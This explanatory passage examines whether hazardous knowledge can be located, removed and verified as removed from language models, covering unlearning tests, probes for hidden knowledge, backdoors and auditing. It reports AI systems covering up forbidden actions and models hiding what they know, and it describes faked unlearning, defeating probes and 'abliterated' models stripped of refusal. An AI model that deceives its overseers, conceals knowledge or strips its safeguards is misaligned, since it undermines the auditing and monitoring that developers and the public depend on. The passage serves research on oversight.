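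One reason is that newer models can do more without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI's report that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The other main reason is a growing need for investigations. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and explaining such an incident often requires knowing what the model was representing when it acted.

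Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems and measuring progress with experiments. Neither change is evidence that knowledge is too distributed to locate. But unlike deletion, monitoring is a goal that a team can pursue without settling that question.

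### Verifying that something is absent

An auditor who finds clear signs of hazardous knowledge has shown that the model has it, but one who finds none may have looked in the wrong place. Removing the knowledge from one site is also little evidence that it is gone from the others. Suppose a model can reach a fact by several routes, and a search has an independent 90% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding every route that needs to be removed is 90% if there is one, 59% if there are five, and 12% if there are 20.

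Testing outputs has a similar limit. If none of 300 randomly chosen prompts recovers the knowledge, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of prompts of that kind would. The result doesn't cover other kinds of prompt, such as those designed by an attacker.

Internal tests can add to this evidence. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a forensic test in which examiners show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and check for a stronger response to the true one. Dingeto took multiple-choice questions that a model normally answers correctly and calculated the average difference between its internal state at the right option and at the wrong ones, which defines a direction. On a new question, the option whose internal state lies furthest along that direction is the one the model appears to recognize as correct.

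When prompts told eight models to hide what they knew, this method identified the right answer 70% to 87% of the time. On questions that the models couldn't normally answer, it succeeded 28% to 40% of the time. It also worked on a model trained to give wrong answers unless a trigger was present. But after unlearning with RMU or NPO, the score fell to about the level for questions whose answers the model had never known.

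Dingeto concludes that the test can distinguish hidden knowledge from erased knowledge, meaning knowledge that no prompt, password or trigger brings back. This is a weaker standard than removal from the weights, and Dingeto accepts that light fine-tuning can restore some of what unlearning suppressed. RMU lowered the score most completely, but it could have done so by scrambling the internal states without removing the knowledge. Gupta and colleagues used prompts alone to recover answers from a different model after RMU. A high score is therefore good evidence that knowledge is present, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it is absent. Dingeto also warns that training a model to hide its recognition can defeat the test.

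A dishonest provider could also fake unlearning. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) designed an attack in which the provider leaves the model's internal representations unchanged but returns answers that pass output-based checks. Their verifier compares the model's internal states before and after unlearning. It also examines matched material that the model should have kept, to distinguish a targeted change from general drift. Its mean accuracy was 98.9% in one set of tests and 94.9% in another, and it rejected more than 99% of the deceptive submissions in both. The verifier makes it hard to pass off an unchanged model as an unlearned one, but a method that scrambles the states without removing the knowledge might still pass, because the states would have changed.

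Checking a model neuron by neuron could miss knowledge that depends on many weak activations. Tigges and colleagues found that they could describe what a neuron does more precisely when it fired more strongly. Their descriptions were still good enough to produce text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a corpus of ten billion tokens did, which could help an auditor search for triggers.

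### Changing what a probe has found

Even a reliable probe may not show where or how to intervene. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to eight billion parameters by pushing their activations in a chosen direction. They built one direction from the questions in an earlier Anthropic study, which had used probes to catch models with backdoors. It worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger.

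Other interventions have done better. Shone and Dunlap found that intervening on neurons could steer a model's behavior about as well as trained methods. When Dingeto added the recognition direction to a wrong option, one model chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. The model uses the direction, but adding it failed in about four cases out of five.

The more components an edit has to change, the more other knowledge it can disturb. If a fact depends on 100 neurons and each also contributes to ten other facts, an edit could affect up to 1,000 other facts. The damage could still be small if the edit changes each neuron only slightly and the combined change is in a direction that the other facts don't depend on.

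Standard tests can miss this damage. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) points out that the material researchers use to check for side effects is often far from the subject they removed, so severe damage to closely related, safe knowledge can go unnoticed. For example, MMLU covers 57 subjects, so if an edit lowered a model's accuracy in virology by 25 percentage points and didn't affect the other subjects, the average across subjects would fall by less than half a point. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss damage to a model's written answers.

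### Who benefits from concentration?

Concentrated knowledge would be easier for a developer to remove before release. But anyone who downloads the weights can also remove parts of what a model learned, including safety behavior the developer added. Harabor and colleagues report that over 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, a term for models altered to rarely refuse requests. People have downloaded some of them millions of times.

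These alterations remove a single direction associated with refusal from a model's activations. Many neurons may contribute to that direction, so a behavior can be spread across neurons and still be easy to remove. A developer who looked only at the number of neurons involved would be too confident that safety training is hard to undo.

A developer would want hazardous knowledge in a small region that they can delete, and safety behavior so closely tied to useful abilities that removing it would ruin the model. Hazardous knowledge and safety behavior would both become easier to remove if larger models concentrate everything, and harder if they spread everything out. Suppression that depends on a small switch, as it did in several of the unlearned models that Shone and Dunlap studied, is especially fragile because other people can reverse it too.

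### What a claim of removal should include

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers use "unlearning" for too many different things. They would reserve it for cases where a developer specifies exactly which training data to forget and produces a model that is nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without that data. One common version of this requirement is

Pr[X ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Y ∈ S] + δ

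and the same with X and Y exchanged. X is the unlearned model's behavior, Y is the retrained model's, S is any set of outcomes, and ε and δ set how much difference to allow.

Suppose the retrained model answers a question correctly 5% of the time by guessing, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.01. The unlearned model must then be right between 3.6% and 6.5% of the time. A model that always refuses is never right, so it fails, although it would get a perfect score on a test that rewards low accuracy.

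Hazardous knowledge rarely comes from a precise list of documents, and Yoon and colleagues would call its removal something other than unlearning. A comparison with a model that never learned the material is still useful, and a credible claim of removal should state four things:

1. *The notion of localization.* The developer should say whether the evidence concerns representational, causal or editable localization. Only evidence of editable localization comes close to showing removal, and the developer must still show that no other copy remains.
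2. *The budget.* The claim should give the size of the edit as both a count and a share. The figures from inneratom-ai imply that 1% of the neurons is about 370 in the smallest Gemma 3 model and 13,300 in the largest. An equally large edit to random neurons would show how much of the effect comes from the choice of location.
3. *The tests.* These should vary the wording and format, include questions that follow from the knowledge, and cover safe subjects close to the removed one. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists further ways to recover knowledge, including retraining, sampling many answers, and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely.
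4. *The comparison.* The same tests should go to a model that never learned the material, because an attack can itself lead a model to produce an answer that looks like recovered knowledge.

The comparison is the most expensive part because it may require a second training run with filtered data. A smaller pair of models would cost less but would not show whether the result holds at full size. A developer could also retrain the edited model on the "removed" facts and on invented facts that are equally hard to guess, and compare how quickly it learns each set.

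### Testing one developer's claim

Suppose the developer of an open-weight model announces that editing 1% of its neurons has removed hazardous knowledge of virology. As evidence, the developer reports that accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell from 71% to 26%, while the MMLU score barely changed. An auditor then runs more tests, with these invented results:

| Test | Original model | Edited model | Model that never learned the material |
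|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a letter | 71% | 26% | 30% |
| Ranking the full text of each answer | 73% | 58% | 33% |
| Held-out questions after retraining on other hazardous facts | 74% | 66% | 36% |
| Safe questions about vaccines and immunity | 80% | 64% | 77% |

The auditor can estimate how much knowledge remains by comparing the three models:

share retained = (edited − never learned) / (original − never learned)

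On the first test, the share is slightly negative, which looks like complete removal. On the second, it is 25/40, or about 63%, and after retraining it is 30/38, or about 79%. As in Deeb and Roger's test, the last two results suggest that most of the knowledge was still in the weights.

The last row shows that the edit also did unnecessary damage. The model that never learned the hazardous material scores only 3 points below the original on safe questions, while the edited model scores 16 points below it. The developer could fairly say that the edit suppresses hazardous answers on one kind of test, but not that it removed the knowledge.

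If the edited model had matched the comparison model in every row, the claim would be much stronger. To show that the knowledge had been in the edited 1%, the auditor would still need evidence that equally good edits to other regions are less durable.

### Oversight without editing

A company that keeps its weights private has little reason to make editing its main safeguard. It can limit who uses the model and run a classifier that blocks dangerous answers. Neither depends on where the model stores its knowledge, because access controls apply to users and the classifier examines text. If the classifier fails, the company can replace it without retraining the main model. It can also add monitors that read the model's activations, and distributed knowledge does little to hinder these monitors.

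These safeguards stop working once the weights are public. Yoon and colleagues note that filters around a model leave its weights unchanged, so anyone who runs their own copy can leave the filters out. The developer also can't monitor or recall that copy. Protection for an open-weight release therefore has to come from what the weights contain. This makes filtering the training data more attractive, and a developer who relies on editing instead should meet the full standard of evidence before releasing the model.
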